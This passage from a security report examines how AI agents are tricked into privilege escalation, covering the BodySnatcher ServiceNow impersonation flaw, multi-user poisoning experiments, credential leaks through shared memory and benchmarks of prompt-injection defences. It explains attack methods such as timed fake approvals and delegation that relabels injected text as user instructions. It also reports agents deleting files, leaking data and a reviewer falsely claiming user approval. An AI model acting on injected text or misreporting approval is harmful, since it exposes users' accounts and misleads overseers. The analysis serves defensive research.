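The case also shows that the least-trusted-author rule depends on knowing who the caller is. The caller was the only outside author in the chat, so the rule would have limited the assistant to what the caller could do. Meta's system should have treated an unidentified caller as a member of the public, who may ask for a reset link to be sent to the address on file and little else. Instead, it in effect accepted the caller's claim to be the owner and granted the caller the owner's rights.

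### BodySnatcher: posing as an administrator

ServiceNow's software also accepted a false identity, but it did so before any agent was involved. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, who also demonstrated the ticket attack on Now Assist, found the flaw and reported it in October 2025.

Before it had AI agents, ServiceNow offered a chatbot called Virtual Agent, which follows fixed workflows for tasks such as filing a ticket. Companies can connect it to outside programs such as Slack, so employees can use it without logging in to ServiceNow. When a message arrives from outside, the server has to check which program sent it and which employee it is for. ServiceNow later opened this channel to AI agents, and the new connections did both checks badly.

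An outside program identified itself with a fixed secret, much like a password. ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to all its customers, so anyone who learned it could use it against any company where these connections were active. The server identified the employee by email address alone, without a second factor.

An outsider with the secret and an administrator's email address could therefore send messages as that administrator. The company's usual login protections did not apply, because the outsider never went through the login page.

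### What the agent added

Costello thinks the authentication flaw alone posed relatively little danger. An outsider could have messaged a company's human support staff in the administrator's name, perhaps asking them to create an account for a contractor. But the replies went to an address the outsider didn't control, so the outsider couldn't read them or answer questions, and a careful support worker might have grown suspicious.

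An agent could do the work without returning a readable reply. Costello found that an internal workflow for starting ServiceNow's agents would run any active agent for a user with the right permissions. An agent could therefore be dangerous even if the company had never deployed it, although customers generally believed they had to make an agent available in a chat channel before it could run.

One such agent came with the product and had the same identifier at every customer. It managed records, like the agent exploited through the planted ticket in Costello's other research, and one of its tools could create a record in any table. ServiceNow stores user accounts and users' roles as records in separate tables, so the tool could also create an administrator.

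In the demonstration, Costello posed as an administrator and asked the agent to create a new user and give it the administrator role. Assigning the role required the new user's identifier, which he couldn't see because he received no replies. But he had put both steps in one request, so the agent could use the identifier of the user it had just created. Costello then used the ordinary password reset to log in as the new administrator.

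The agent asked for confirmation before it created each record. Costello couldn't see the question, but he could predict when it would come. He waited eight to ten seconds, sent his approval under the same false identity, and then did the same for the role. The confirmation failed because the system put the question to whoever had made the request. It might have worked if the system had required the real administrator to answer on their own phone.

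The two weaknesses contributed different things:

| Could an outsider pose as an administrator? | Could the agent add records to any table? | What the outsider could achieve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | Send one-way messages in the administrator's name, and misuse whatever narrower agents the company had |
| No | Yes | Nothing by this route |
| Yes | Yes | Create an administrator account and log in to it |

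The authentication flaw was the more basic of the two, since fixing it would have kept the outsider out. With the flaw in place, session binding gave no protection, because the server had misidentified the user.

It is less obvious that the agent had excessive agency, because a real administrator is allowed to create other administrators, so the agent stayed within the user's rights. But it probably had more power than its task required. ServiceNow supplied it as an example of how to manage records, which hardly requires write access to the table of roles. ServiceNow's own classification fits this reading. GCVE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform* (2026), a public record of the flaw, shows that the company described the flaw as impersonation but filed it under "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges".

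The escalation was vertical and unusually steep. The outsider started without an account and ended with the highest role in the system.

### ServiceNow's fixes

AppOmni reported the flaw, now listed as CVE-2025-12420, on 23 October 2025. A week later ServiceNow addressed both weaknesses by replacing the shared credentials and removing the record-management agent. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that most customers whose systems ServiceNow hosts received the fix on 30 October. Customers who run the software themselves had to install an update.

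ServiceNow disclosed the flaw on 12 January 2026 and rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. It said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix, and two days later the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. These findings are reassuring but not conclusive, because the server treated an impersonator's messages as the administrator's own. To detect an intrusion, a company would have had to notice an administrator account that nobody remembered creating.

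AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found up to then. Severity here means how much an attacker could have done. The Instagram flaw gave an attacker much less power, but thieves found it first and used it for weeks.

Costello warns that the fixes removed one secret and one agent, but customers can still build equally powerful agents. He recommends requiring a second factor whenever an outside identity is linked to a ServiceNow account, which would have stopped the attack at the impersonation stage. He also recommends reviewing agents before they go live and switching off unused ones.

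Requiring employees to log in through the company's central sign-on system would not have been enough. Costello points out that an attacker could have told the agent to enable direct logins. The attacker could also have told it to create a new programming interface that let anyone read and change the company's records without logging in.

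## Experiments with one agent serving several people

Some agents take requests from several people by design. A household may share one smart-home assistant, a team may add an assistant to its group chat, and a company may let one agent remember its dealings with every customer. The model itself often has to work out who is speaking and what that person may ask for, whereas in the BodySnatcher attack, a server misidentified the sender before any agent was involved.

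An agent serving several people can mistake one person for another, carry one person's text into a task for someone else, or disclose one person's data to another. Researchers produced all three failures in experiments published between November 2025 and October 2026.

### A guest who wants the front door opened

Ji and colleagues tested a smart-home agent that serves an owner and guests. Guests can leave messages for the owner, but only the owner may have the agent open the front door or give someone access to it. In the tests, a guest attempts vertical escalation by trying to make the agent do one of these things. The guest got past each of the three published defences the researchers tested, by a different route each time.

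| Defence | Intended protection | How the guest's text got through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SecAlign | Fine-tuning makes the model itself more resistant to planted instructions | The owner's request and the guest's order reached the model joined together |
| IsolateGPT | A central model (the hub) plans the task, separate models (the spokes) each handle one tool, and the system flags calls outside the plan | Text planted in a document store reached the hub, which had no isolation. In another test it reached a spoke that handled intermediate steps and lacked proper permission checks |
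| CaMeL | One model plans the tool calls from the user's request alone, and a second reads untrusted text but can't change the plan | The plan stayed the same, but the guest's message supplied a false value for one of the calls |

SecAlign failed partly because the model received the owner's and the guest's words as one piece of text, so it had little basis for giving the owner's more authority. Ji and colleagues conclude that each user needs a separate context.

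In the CaMeL test, the owner asked the agent to give her daughter access and said that the daughter's ID was in a recent message. The agent correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But the attacker had added text with a different ID to the message, so the agent followed its plan and gave access to the wrong person. CaMeL can also restrict where a value may come from, but Ji and colleagues don't mention setting such a restriction for the door. A strict restriction would have rejected both IDs because they came from the message, so the owner would have had to type her daughter's ID herself.

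These are case studies, and Ji and colleagues don't report how many attempts they made in any of them. They say only that the attack on SecAlign had "a practically high feasibility". One success shows that an attack is possible, but not how often it works or whether it would work with another model. The researchers were also arguing for their own defence, SEAgent.

A larger test of IsolateGPT used an extended version of InjecAgent, a standard collection of attacks on agents. Text planted in the hub's documents got the agent to run a harmful function in 43 to 55 per cent of tests, depending on the kind of harm. Attacks through the spokes worked in only 3 to 6 per cent. The weakness in the hub is therefore well established, but attacks through the spokes are much less reliable. The tests didn't include a guest or an owner, so they are weak evidence of how often a household would be at risk.

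### Standing orders in a group chat

In a group chat, everyone who writes to the agent is a legitimate user, so an attacker doesn't have to hide instructions in a document. *MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a member who asks the agent to include a certain link in all reminders. When another member later asks for a reminder, the agent adds the link, which leads to a phishing site.

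The researchers call this cross-user poisoning. It is a form of cross-user prompt injection in which the planted text looks like a user's request, so training the model to obey users and distrust documents doesn't help much.

Patlan and colleagues took 111 airline booking, office work and Slack messaging tasks from existing tests of single-user agents and rewrote them for groups. In a flight booking, for example, one traveller might know the dates while a companion holds the payment details. GPT-4.1-mini simulated the users. The researchers paired the tasks with 14 attacks to make 495 test cases. They counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's whole sequence of actions while serving another user.

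| Model | Attacks completed, no filter | Attacks completed, with an input filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.9% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.4% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 51.0% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 18.8% | 6.8% |

The smallest model did best, perhaps because it was worse at carrying out anybody's instructions. The filter, made by the company Protect AI, looks for planted instructions. A stricter filter would be awkward in a group chat, because colleagues give the agent instructions all the time.

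The same models resisted ordinary prompt injection well. On the Slack tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 carried out 1 per cent of attacks planted in documents and other retrieved data, but 98 per cent of those that came from another user. The comparison somewhat overstates the models' defences against planted documents, because the researchers used standard attack templates from 2024 rather than tailored text, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

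The attacks also kept working after the attacker stopped writing. When five tasks ran at once, most successful attacks affected at least four of them. The attacker's message stayed in the shared history, and the agent reread it before each reply.

Patlan and colleagues trace the problem to the input format of chat models, which distinguishes a "user" from an "assistant" but not one user from another. A developer can put a name in front of each message, but the model has to interpret that name like any other text.

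The four models date from 2025, and the users were simulated. But the researchers also attacked two real group assistants, using their own server and accounts. They bypassed the safeguards of one, Continua, and got a malicious link into another user's reminder. They got the other, ElizaOS, to send cryptocurrency to another user's account.

### Six agents, their owners and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom and let people attack them however they liked. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks with six agents built on OpenClaw, the software that the unauthorised Cline release installed. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, an email account, files, access to a Discord chat server and the ability to run commands on its own virtual machine. Other people could also write to the agents, which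 had to work out whom to obey from their instructions and the conversation alone.

Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner of an agent called Ash before one of them found a method that worked. That researcher first changed their Discord display name to the owner's. In their existing channel, Ash detected that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name, and Ash accepted them as its owner. On the researcher's orders, Ash deleted the files that held its memory and settings, changed its name and handed over administrative access. This was vertical escalation through mistaken identity.

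In other cases, agents obeyed people they had no reason to think were their owners. The two Claude agents listed, moved and disclosed files for a researcher who wasn't their owner. Another researcher told Ash that time was running out. Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine unrelated ones. An agent called Jarvis refused to reveal a Social Security number contained in an email, but when asked for the whole email, it supplied the number along with a bank account number. Rephrasing the request was enough to get around the refusal, which should have depended on who was asking.

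A third researcher used one conversation with Ash to control its behaviour in later ones. He persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to save a link to the document in its memory. The document was on a website where he could still edit it, and he later added instructions. Ash followed them, removing people from the server and trying to get other agents to shut down. Ash also shared the link with another agent without being asked.

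The agents refused a good deal as well:

- One agent rejected instructions hidden in encoded text and in an image, and more than 14 attempts to claim authority with fake administrator tags.
- An agent declined to forge the sender of an email, even after several assurances that it was a harmless exercise.
- Jarvis wouldn't alter a bank account number in the stored emails, although it had shown those emails to the same researcher.
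- Both Claude agents, Doug and Mira, rejected an email from somebody who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account.

The last refusal was less sound than it looked, because Doug and Mira checked the email's claim that a Discord account had been stolen by asking that account. A thief in control of it would have given the same reassuring answer.

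One agent's refusal is also weak evidence that a similar agent will refuse. Doug and Mira ran on the same model and had the same owner, but when a researcher asked each to move a file, Doug refused and Mira did it. Doug later warned Mira about the researcher, and Mira said it would stop complying with such requests.

Shapira and colleagues say they didn't try to estimate failure rates and didn't record every failed attempt. The software was at an early stage, and the agents had far more freedom than a careful company would allow. The study is good evidence that these failures can happen with capable models, but it can't show which of the two models is safer, since different people attacked them in different ways.

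### Guarding one person's data from another

In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models disclose protected data. They tested 26 models, partly by having each one control access to a resource, such as a salary database that an HR director might be allowed to consult but an engineer might not. Simulated employees wrote to the model over as many as ten rounds, and in some tests the unauthorised ones lied about having permission, applied pressure or used role-play.

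Each model got a privacy score for withholding data from unauthorised people and a utility score for serving authorised ones, both out of 100. Many models did well on one at the expense of the other:

| Model | Privacy | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever leaked data, but it also failed to give many people data they had a right to. GLM-5.3 came closest to preventing leaks while still giving authorized people their data, which suggests that the trade-off isn't inevitable.

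Privacy scores also tended to fall as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 in the first round and 91.1 in the tenth, so a company that tests an agent with a single question could overestimate how well it keeps secrets. Even a score of 98 would be poor for an ordinary database, which refuses every unauthorised query.

### A memory that mixes everyone's passwords

An agent can misuse one person's access on another's behalf even without an attacker. Many agents save notes for later, and if several users share one store, a note written while serving Alice can turn up when the agent is working for Bob. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when such a note contains a password.

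One experiment used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users, and put 763 of the users' past logins into one store. For each task, the agent received the five most relevant notes from the store. For 84.7 per cent of the apps the tasks required, these notes included another user's login.

The agents rarely used other people's passwords. DeepSeek Flash acted in another person's account in at most 3 of 60 runs, depending on how the notes were written, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of its 30 runs. Counting how often a stranger's password reaches the model would therefore greatly exaggerate the harm in this setting.

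The results were very different in a harsher test, in which the researchers replaced the user's own login for one app with another person's valid login and presented it as the user's record. Seven models, including GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, each attempted 35 tasks. Every model used the wrong login in at least 28 tasks, and the other person's account changed in 4 to 15 runs per model. In one run, an agent using DeepSeek Flash bought a pair of earbuds with the other person's saved card, even though the note named the login's owner in a tag at the end of the line. AppWorld's automatic check marked the task as a success.

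This is accidental horizontal escalation, in which the agent becomes a confused deputy without anyone trying to trick it. It also requires fairly unusual conditions. When the user's own login was in memory alongside the wrong one, DeepSeek Flash used the wrong login in 1 of 35 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in none.

So and colleagues compared two versions of notes about earlier sessions, identical except that one named each session's owner. Naming the owner reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. A general instruction to use only the requester's logins helped much less, reducing misuse of unlabelled records from 31 to 25 of 35 runs for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 31 to 13 for DeepSeek Flash.

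But the model relies on whatever name the note contains. When So and colleagues wrongly labelled the other person's login as the user's own, misuse returned, reaching 30 or more of 35 runs in some versions. An attacker who could write to the memory could add the same false label. The researchers therefore recommend taking the owner's name from the authenticated session when the agent saves the note, and treating the label as a second layer behind access control.

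### What separate contexts prevent, and what they cost

The most thorough remedy is to give each user a separate conversation history and memory. Under the least-trusted-author rule, an agent in a group chat with ten authors may do only what every one of them could do, which may be little more than posting in the chat. If each person has a context that contains nobody else's text, the agent can use that person's full rights.

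Separating users' data in shared memory works well. In experiments by So and colleagues, only dividing the memory store by user kept other people's logins out of the prompt entirely. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a study by Mudgal and colleagues in which dividing the store, filtering notes by owner, and checking ownership after retrieval each blocked leaks between simulated users on its own.

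So and colleagues tried a filter that kept only notes attributed to the requester. It stopped the misuse, but it left the memory empty for at least 44 of 60 tasks, because most of the retrieved notes belonged to other people. How much this loss matters depends on what the memory holds. A filter by owner would rightly withhold a stranger's password, but it would also remove colleagues' useful notes.

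Users who work as a group are harder to separate, because they need to see some of each other's text. Patlan and colleagues tried a compromise in which a small model sorts messages by task and the agent sees only the history of the current task. No attack succeeded in any of the three settings. However, GPT-4.1's completion rate on Slack tasks fell from 81.3 to 66.7 per cent, because the sorting sometimes hid information that people needed. The rate fell by 2.6 percentage points on airline tasks and rose by about 3 on office tasks. An attacker in the same task group can still poison that task's history, and the protection depends on the small model sorting messages correctly.

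Separating the speakers is also not enough if the model holds the protected data in every conversation. Yang and colleagues repeated their access tests on four models under that condition, with only one person in each conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 guarded the data better without the other speakers. GPT-5.2 leaked it in 32 per cent of conversations when alone with an attacker, but in none when legitimate users were also present. Yang and colleagues think the legitimate users' requests reminded the model of the policy. No reminder would have been needed if the server had kept the data out of the attacker's conversation. All four models served authorised people better one at a time, so separation can make an agent more useful as well as safer.

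In the meeting tests, the agent found a valid time 15 to 32 percentage points more often when one organiser spoke for everybody than when it dealt with each participant. But the organiser already had all the calendars. In practice, participants would have to share their calendars with the organiser, who would then have to decide what to pass on to the agent.

In SEAgent, Ji and colleagues also rely on separate contexts to stop a malicious guest from speaking directly to the owner's agent. They argue from the design that this works, but don't test it in their experiments. Separate contexts should stop the attack on SecAlign, in which the two people's words arrived together, but they can't stop the attack on CaMeL, because the owner wanted the agent to read a message that somebody else had left.

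Separate contexts also don't help when the system misidentifies the speaker, because an impostor then receives the owner's context. They can even make impersonation easier. The agent Ash had become suspicious of the false owner in the shared channel, but the new private channel contained none of that history, so Ash could identify the speaker only by display name.

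## Defences that rely on judgement: training, filters and human approval

Users may want an agent to read text that other people wrote, such as a guest's message or product reviews. Blocking that text would make the agent less useful, so the agent has to use it without obeying any instructions it contains. Developers have tried training models to ignore such instructions, adding filters that look for attacks, and asking people to approve the agent's actions. Each method works only if the model, the filter or the person recognises a bad instruction.

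### Training a model to rank its instructions

A chat model receives its context as a series of labelled messages. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into three levels. System messages hold the developer's standing instructions, user messages hold the user's requests, and tool messages hold the output of functions, such as a file or a web page.

Developers train models to follow system messages over user messages, and user messages over tool output, a ranking researchers call the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's published rules for its models give tool output no authority by default, while Anthropic describes a similar but less strict ranking.

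When the shopper in the example shop asks about a kettle, the question is a user message and the reviews are tool output. If a review contains an instruction to buy ten kettles, a well-trained model should ignore it because it appears in tool output. That would prevent horizontal escalation, and also vertical escalation if an administrator's agent read a review containing an instruction to cut a price.

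But the hierarchy ranks types of message, not people. If the shopper asks for a price cut directly, the request gets the full priority of a user message, and the model has no reason to refuse unless the developer's instructions forbid it. In a group chat, everyone's messages have the same priority, which probably helps explain why another user's instructions misled Claude Sonnet 4 so easily in the tests by Patlan and colleagues. The training targets instructions hidden in documents, and does little to stop users from asking an agent with excessive privileges to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves.

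### Filters on what comes in and what goes out

A filter is usually a second, smaller model that estimates how likely a piece of text is to be an attack. Developers train it on harmless text and known injections, and the surrounding software blocks any text that scores above a threshold.

A filter can inspect the text an agent reads or the actions it proposes. Anthropic does both in some products. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes probes that examine tool results before the model acts on them. A setting called auto mode adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls, so an attacker has to get past both the probes and the classifier.

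Injected instructions are difficult to filter out because many legitimate texts also contain instructions. A colleague's email might ask the reader to delete an old file, and an attacker's email might ask for the same thing in the same words. Depending on how strict it is, a filter will either block both emails or admit both.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Developers often test a defence against a fixed collection of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argued that such tests reveal little about how well a defence works against an attacker who knows the defence and keeps trying. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one.

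In their automated attacks, a program proposes several texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results, and uses the best texts to write the next batch. The team also held a competition in which more than 500 people looked for attacks by hand.

More than 90 per cent of the adaptive attacks succeeded against most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. Most of the 12 were meant to stop prompt injection, and these are some of the results:

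| Defence | How it tries to stop injection | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter the text | Over 90% each |
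| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request, and flags any tool call that it repeats | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

With a standard set of stored attacks, the success rate against spotlighting and sandwiching had been as low as 1 per cent. Many of the attacks that beat these defences presented the attacker's action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this, because the agent treats the attacker's action as part of that request.

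The filters failed because successful attack texts often looked like routine company procedure, with no sign of an attempt to override the user. Nasr and colleagues conclude that filters couldn't catch such texts without also blocking many more harmless ones. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

On a subset of the tests, the human participants as a group succeeded in every case, while the search program succeeded in 69 per cent.

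These attackers had plenty of computing power and a search program that received each filter's confidence level, advantages that a criminal might lack. Someone who emails a stranger's agent doesn't get that feedback, but anyone can buy the same product and rehearse on their own account, much as the person Microsoft observed in June 2026 rehearsed on a copy of a documentation project.

The defences can't be ranked by these percentages, because the team didn't use the same tests on all of them. The tests also used models from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since reported much lower rates.

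### Attack rates measured in 2026

The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to inject instructions into agents. It built a benchmark from 1,804 of the attacks that worked on several models. In Anthropic's September 2026 results, attackers succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 0.1 per cent of the time with a single attempt and 1.0 per cent of the time with 15. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant model from another company, with a success rate for attackers of 9.2 per cent at 15 attempts. For most other models, the rate was between 24 and 53 per cent.

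This benchmark uses stored attacks, so it is open to the objection that Nasr and colleagues raised, and Anthropic cites their paper on this point. It therefore also reports tests in which Gray Swan's automated attacker, called Shade, had trained on the very scenarios used in the test. The browser test used attacks first developed against an older Claude model. Here, success means that Fable 5.1, or an older model that answered in its place, followed the planted instruction:

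| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without and with safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, without and with safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26%, 2.05% | 31 and 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%, 12.80% | 38 and 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer by mouse and keyboard | 200 | 0.07%, 0.07% | 2 and 2 of 14 |
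| Browsing | 10 | 2.64%, 0% | 10 and 0 of 110 |

The safeguards were the injection probes in the first three rows and auto mode in the last.

The two coding rows cover the same models and the same 40 scenarios, but the second attacker had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, which raised the attack rate from 9 to 57 per cent. An attack rate therefore depends on both the model and the attacker, and it can become out of date even if the model doesn't change. Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive, since real attackers can't usually practise on the exact task they will meet.

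Another of Anthropic's safeguards made the coding figures worse. When Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64 per cent of requests and accounted for every successful attack. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests. With the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95 per cent of requests, and no attack succeeded on the few that Fable 5.1 answered. This suggests that the newer model is much more resistant, although the classifier may have sent the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8. Either way, customers get both models.

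OpenAI's figures also depend on how the attack arrives. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of an automated attacker's direct attacks, which arrive in the chat itself, but failed more often when attacks came through tools and outside content. The higher rates therefore apply to a planted email or bug report. The security company NeuralTrust reports that the model scored 1.000 for connectors, which link it to other services, and 0.910 for function calling. If those scores are the share of attacks resisted, about one in eleven function-calling attacks succeeded.

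In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules. This result is relevant to callers who try to persuade a support agent to ignore its instructions. It is weaker evidence that the model would resist instructions in a stranger's text during someone else's session.

### How a small rate adds up

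An attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Attempts are independent if the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the next will work. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older model that we can use to check for independence. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, so *p* is 0.047.

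| Attempts | Calculated, if independent | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The formula is fairly close at ten attempts but much too pessimistic at a hundred, probably because scenarios differ. Attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and rarely in others, so a scenario that has withstood 50 attempts will probably withstand the next 50 too.

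The coding tests of Fable 5.1 show the same pattern. With probes on, 2.05 per cent of the earlier attacker's attempts succeeded. If each attempt had independently had that chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would have succeeded at least once in about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in 18.

Still, 18 of 40 is far more than one would expect from a rate of 2 per cent. An attacker can also spread attempts over many victims, as in Anthropic's example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. At the benchmark's single-attempt success rate of 0.1 per cent, that email would succeed against one agent on average. The average would be the same if the attempts weren't independent, but because the agents all run the same model, the email might fail everywhere most of the time and occasionally succeed against many agents at once.

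Repeated attempts also give defenders a chance to notice an attack. An attacker who needs 50 attempts against one company may trigger a series of odd tool calls, which defenders can spot if they log tool calls and review the logs.

### Cheaper models and better wording

Companies that handle large volumes of routine requests have a reason to choose cheaper models. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) summarises tests of 27 models using planted text that contained a request for an unauthorised action. The mean attempt rate was 0.603 for the 12 cheaper models and 0.189 for the 15 flagships. These rates measure attempts rather than breaches, because the test environment blocked any real effect.

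The paper gives no confidence interval for the comparison, so it's hard to say how far the gap would shift with a different selection of models. Rates also varied widely within each group. GPT-4o mini attempted the action in every test and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 98 per cent. The flagship Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never attempted it, but some other flagships had high rates. Mellafe Zuvic has an interest in showing that models can't be trusted to police themselves, since the same paper introduces ScopeGate, a program that checks tool calls before they run.

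Within Anthropic's range, price is a poor guide to how well a model resists prompt injection. Without probes, the stronger coding attacker succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 5 but only 19 per cent against the smaller Sonnet 5, with extended reasoning on for both. Gray Swan had trained the attacker on earlier Claude models, and its methods may have transferred better to one model than to the other.

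In a separate comparison, Mellafe Zuvic also tested two wordings of the same attack, one a blunt order and the other presenting the action as necessary for the user's task. The second wording raised Mistral Large's attempt rate from 2.7 to 45.9 per cent and GLM-4.7's from 28.3 to 100 per cent. All the attacks came from one author's collection, and each test was a single exchange. But the effect matches what Nasr and colleagues found, and a company that tests its agent only with blunt orders could badly overestimate the agent's safety.

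The wording didn't have this effect in every case. With Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, it raised the rate in English from 32 to 52 per cent but lowered it in Spanish from 24 to 4 per cent. In Spanish, the model may have been more resistant or just worse at producing valid tool calls.

### When the software changes the label

The instruction hierarchy works only if the labels are right. The August 2026 study by He and colleagues shows that the software around a model can attach the wrong label.

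Many coding agents can delegate part of a job to a second agent, which starts with a fresh context. The software gives the second agent its task as a user message, even though the first agent wrote it. Suppose the first agent reads a malicious file in a repository. The file enters its context as tool output, which has the lowest level of authority. If the file's text leads the first agent to delegate a step, the second agent receives that step as a user message, so the attacker's instructions gain the user's authority without anyone forging a label.

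In one test, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, read a planted request to start a server that would let outsiders run commands on the machine. It recognised the danger and refused. When the planted text instead told it to delegate the job, a second agent running the same model started the server.

Codex also has an automatic permission review, in which another model decides whether to allow an action. The reviewer rated the action as high risk but allowed it on the grounds that the user had "explicitly approved this exact action", which the user had not done. A filter on actions is supposed to catch what the first model misses, but the same wrong label misled both models.

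He et al. tried 13 harmful goals, such as stealing a key or deleting a database, on six coding agents, with up to ten attempts at each. They first used three known kinds of injection that left the text labelled as tool output. These achieved none of the goals on Claude Code, Codex or Kimi, and at most 7 on the weakest agent, Gemini CLI. With delegation, the attacks achieved all 13 goals on all six agents.

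Three of the agents offered automatic permission review, and the attacks completed every goal with it turned on. Individual attempts succeeded 37 per cent of the time against Claude Code, 59 per cent against Qwen Code and 100 per cent against Codex.

The label is probably only part of the explanation. The second agent also lacks the surrounding text that might have helped the first one recognise the attack, and the researchers adjusted their approach for Claude Code, which was less likely to follow direct orders to delegate. But their results show that a model's good record with labelled tool output doesn't carry over to software that relabels it.

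Other features have the same effect. An agent can store a long-term goal or schedule a task, and the software later presents it as a user message. An attacker may also get the agent to install a custom assistant whose standing instructions are treated as system-level. That attack lasts longer because the instructions are loaded every time the assistant runs.

Agent software could prevent this by recording where text came from and passing that record along at every handoff. The least-trusted-author rule requires the same record.

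### Whether training can solve the problem

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that any of these defences will fully work. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, its technical director for platforms research, compares the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own command separately from the user's text, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

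A language model does not separate instructions from data. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He recommends reducing both the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do, mainly with ordinary code that limits the agent's actions. He also warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection, and says a language model may not suit a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

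NCC Group, the consultancy that proposed the least-trusted-author rule, also treats filters as a supplement to limits on what an agent can do. The NCSC post endorses a rule nearly identical to NCC Group's, under which a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it processes.

Developers can point to rapid progress. Anthropic said in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had improved most at resisting injection in its tests of agent safety. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts had fallen from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent for Opus 5.

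By September the figures for Opus 5 looked weaker. After Gray Swan added 670 attacks and nine scenarios to the results that Anthropic reports, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 4.8 per cent. Attacks succeeded in seven of 110 browser scenarios with the safeguards off and in none with auto mode on. The improvement still appears real, because Fable 5.1 scored 1.0 per cent on the harder version of the benchmark.

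Some of the progress came from filters rather than the model. In Anthropic's earlier browser tests, with 100 attempts per scenario, the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 was 8.0 per cent without safeguards, 7.6 per cent with the previous safeguards and 1.4 per cent with the improved ones.

OpenAI and the NCSC disagree less than the headlines suggest. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and the NCSC accepts that training and filters make attacks harder. The NCSC's argument about architecture shows that nobody can guarantee that every attack will fail, but it leaves open whether the success rate can become low enough for a particular job.

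The acceptable failure rate depends on the harm a failure could cause. A shop could accept one failure in a thousand if the worst result were a silly reply to a customer. That rate would be too high for an agent that holds a software project's release keys and reads issues from anyone, because an attacker can keep filing issues and needs to succeed only once.

### Asking a person to approve

An approval prompt pauses the agent before a tool call and asks the user whether to allow the call. Users have an advantage over any filter because they know what they wanted the agent to do.

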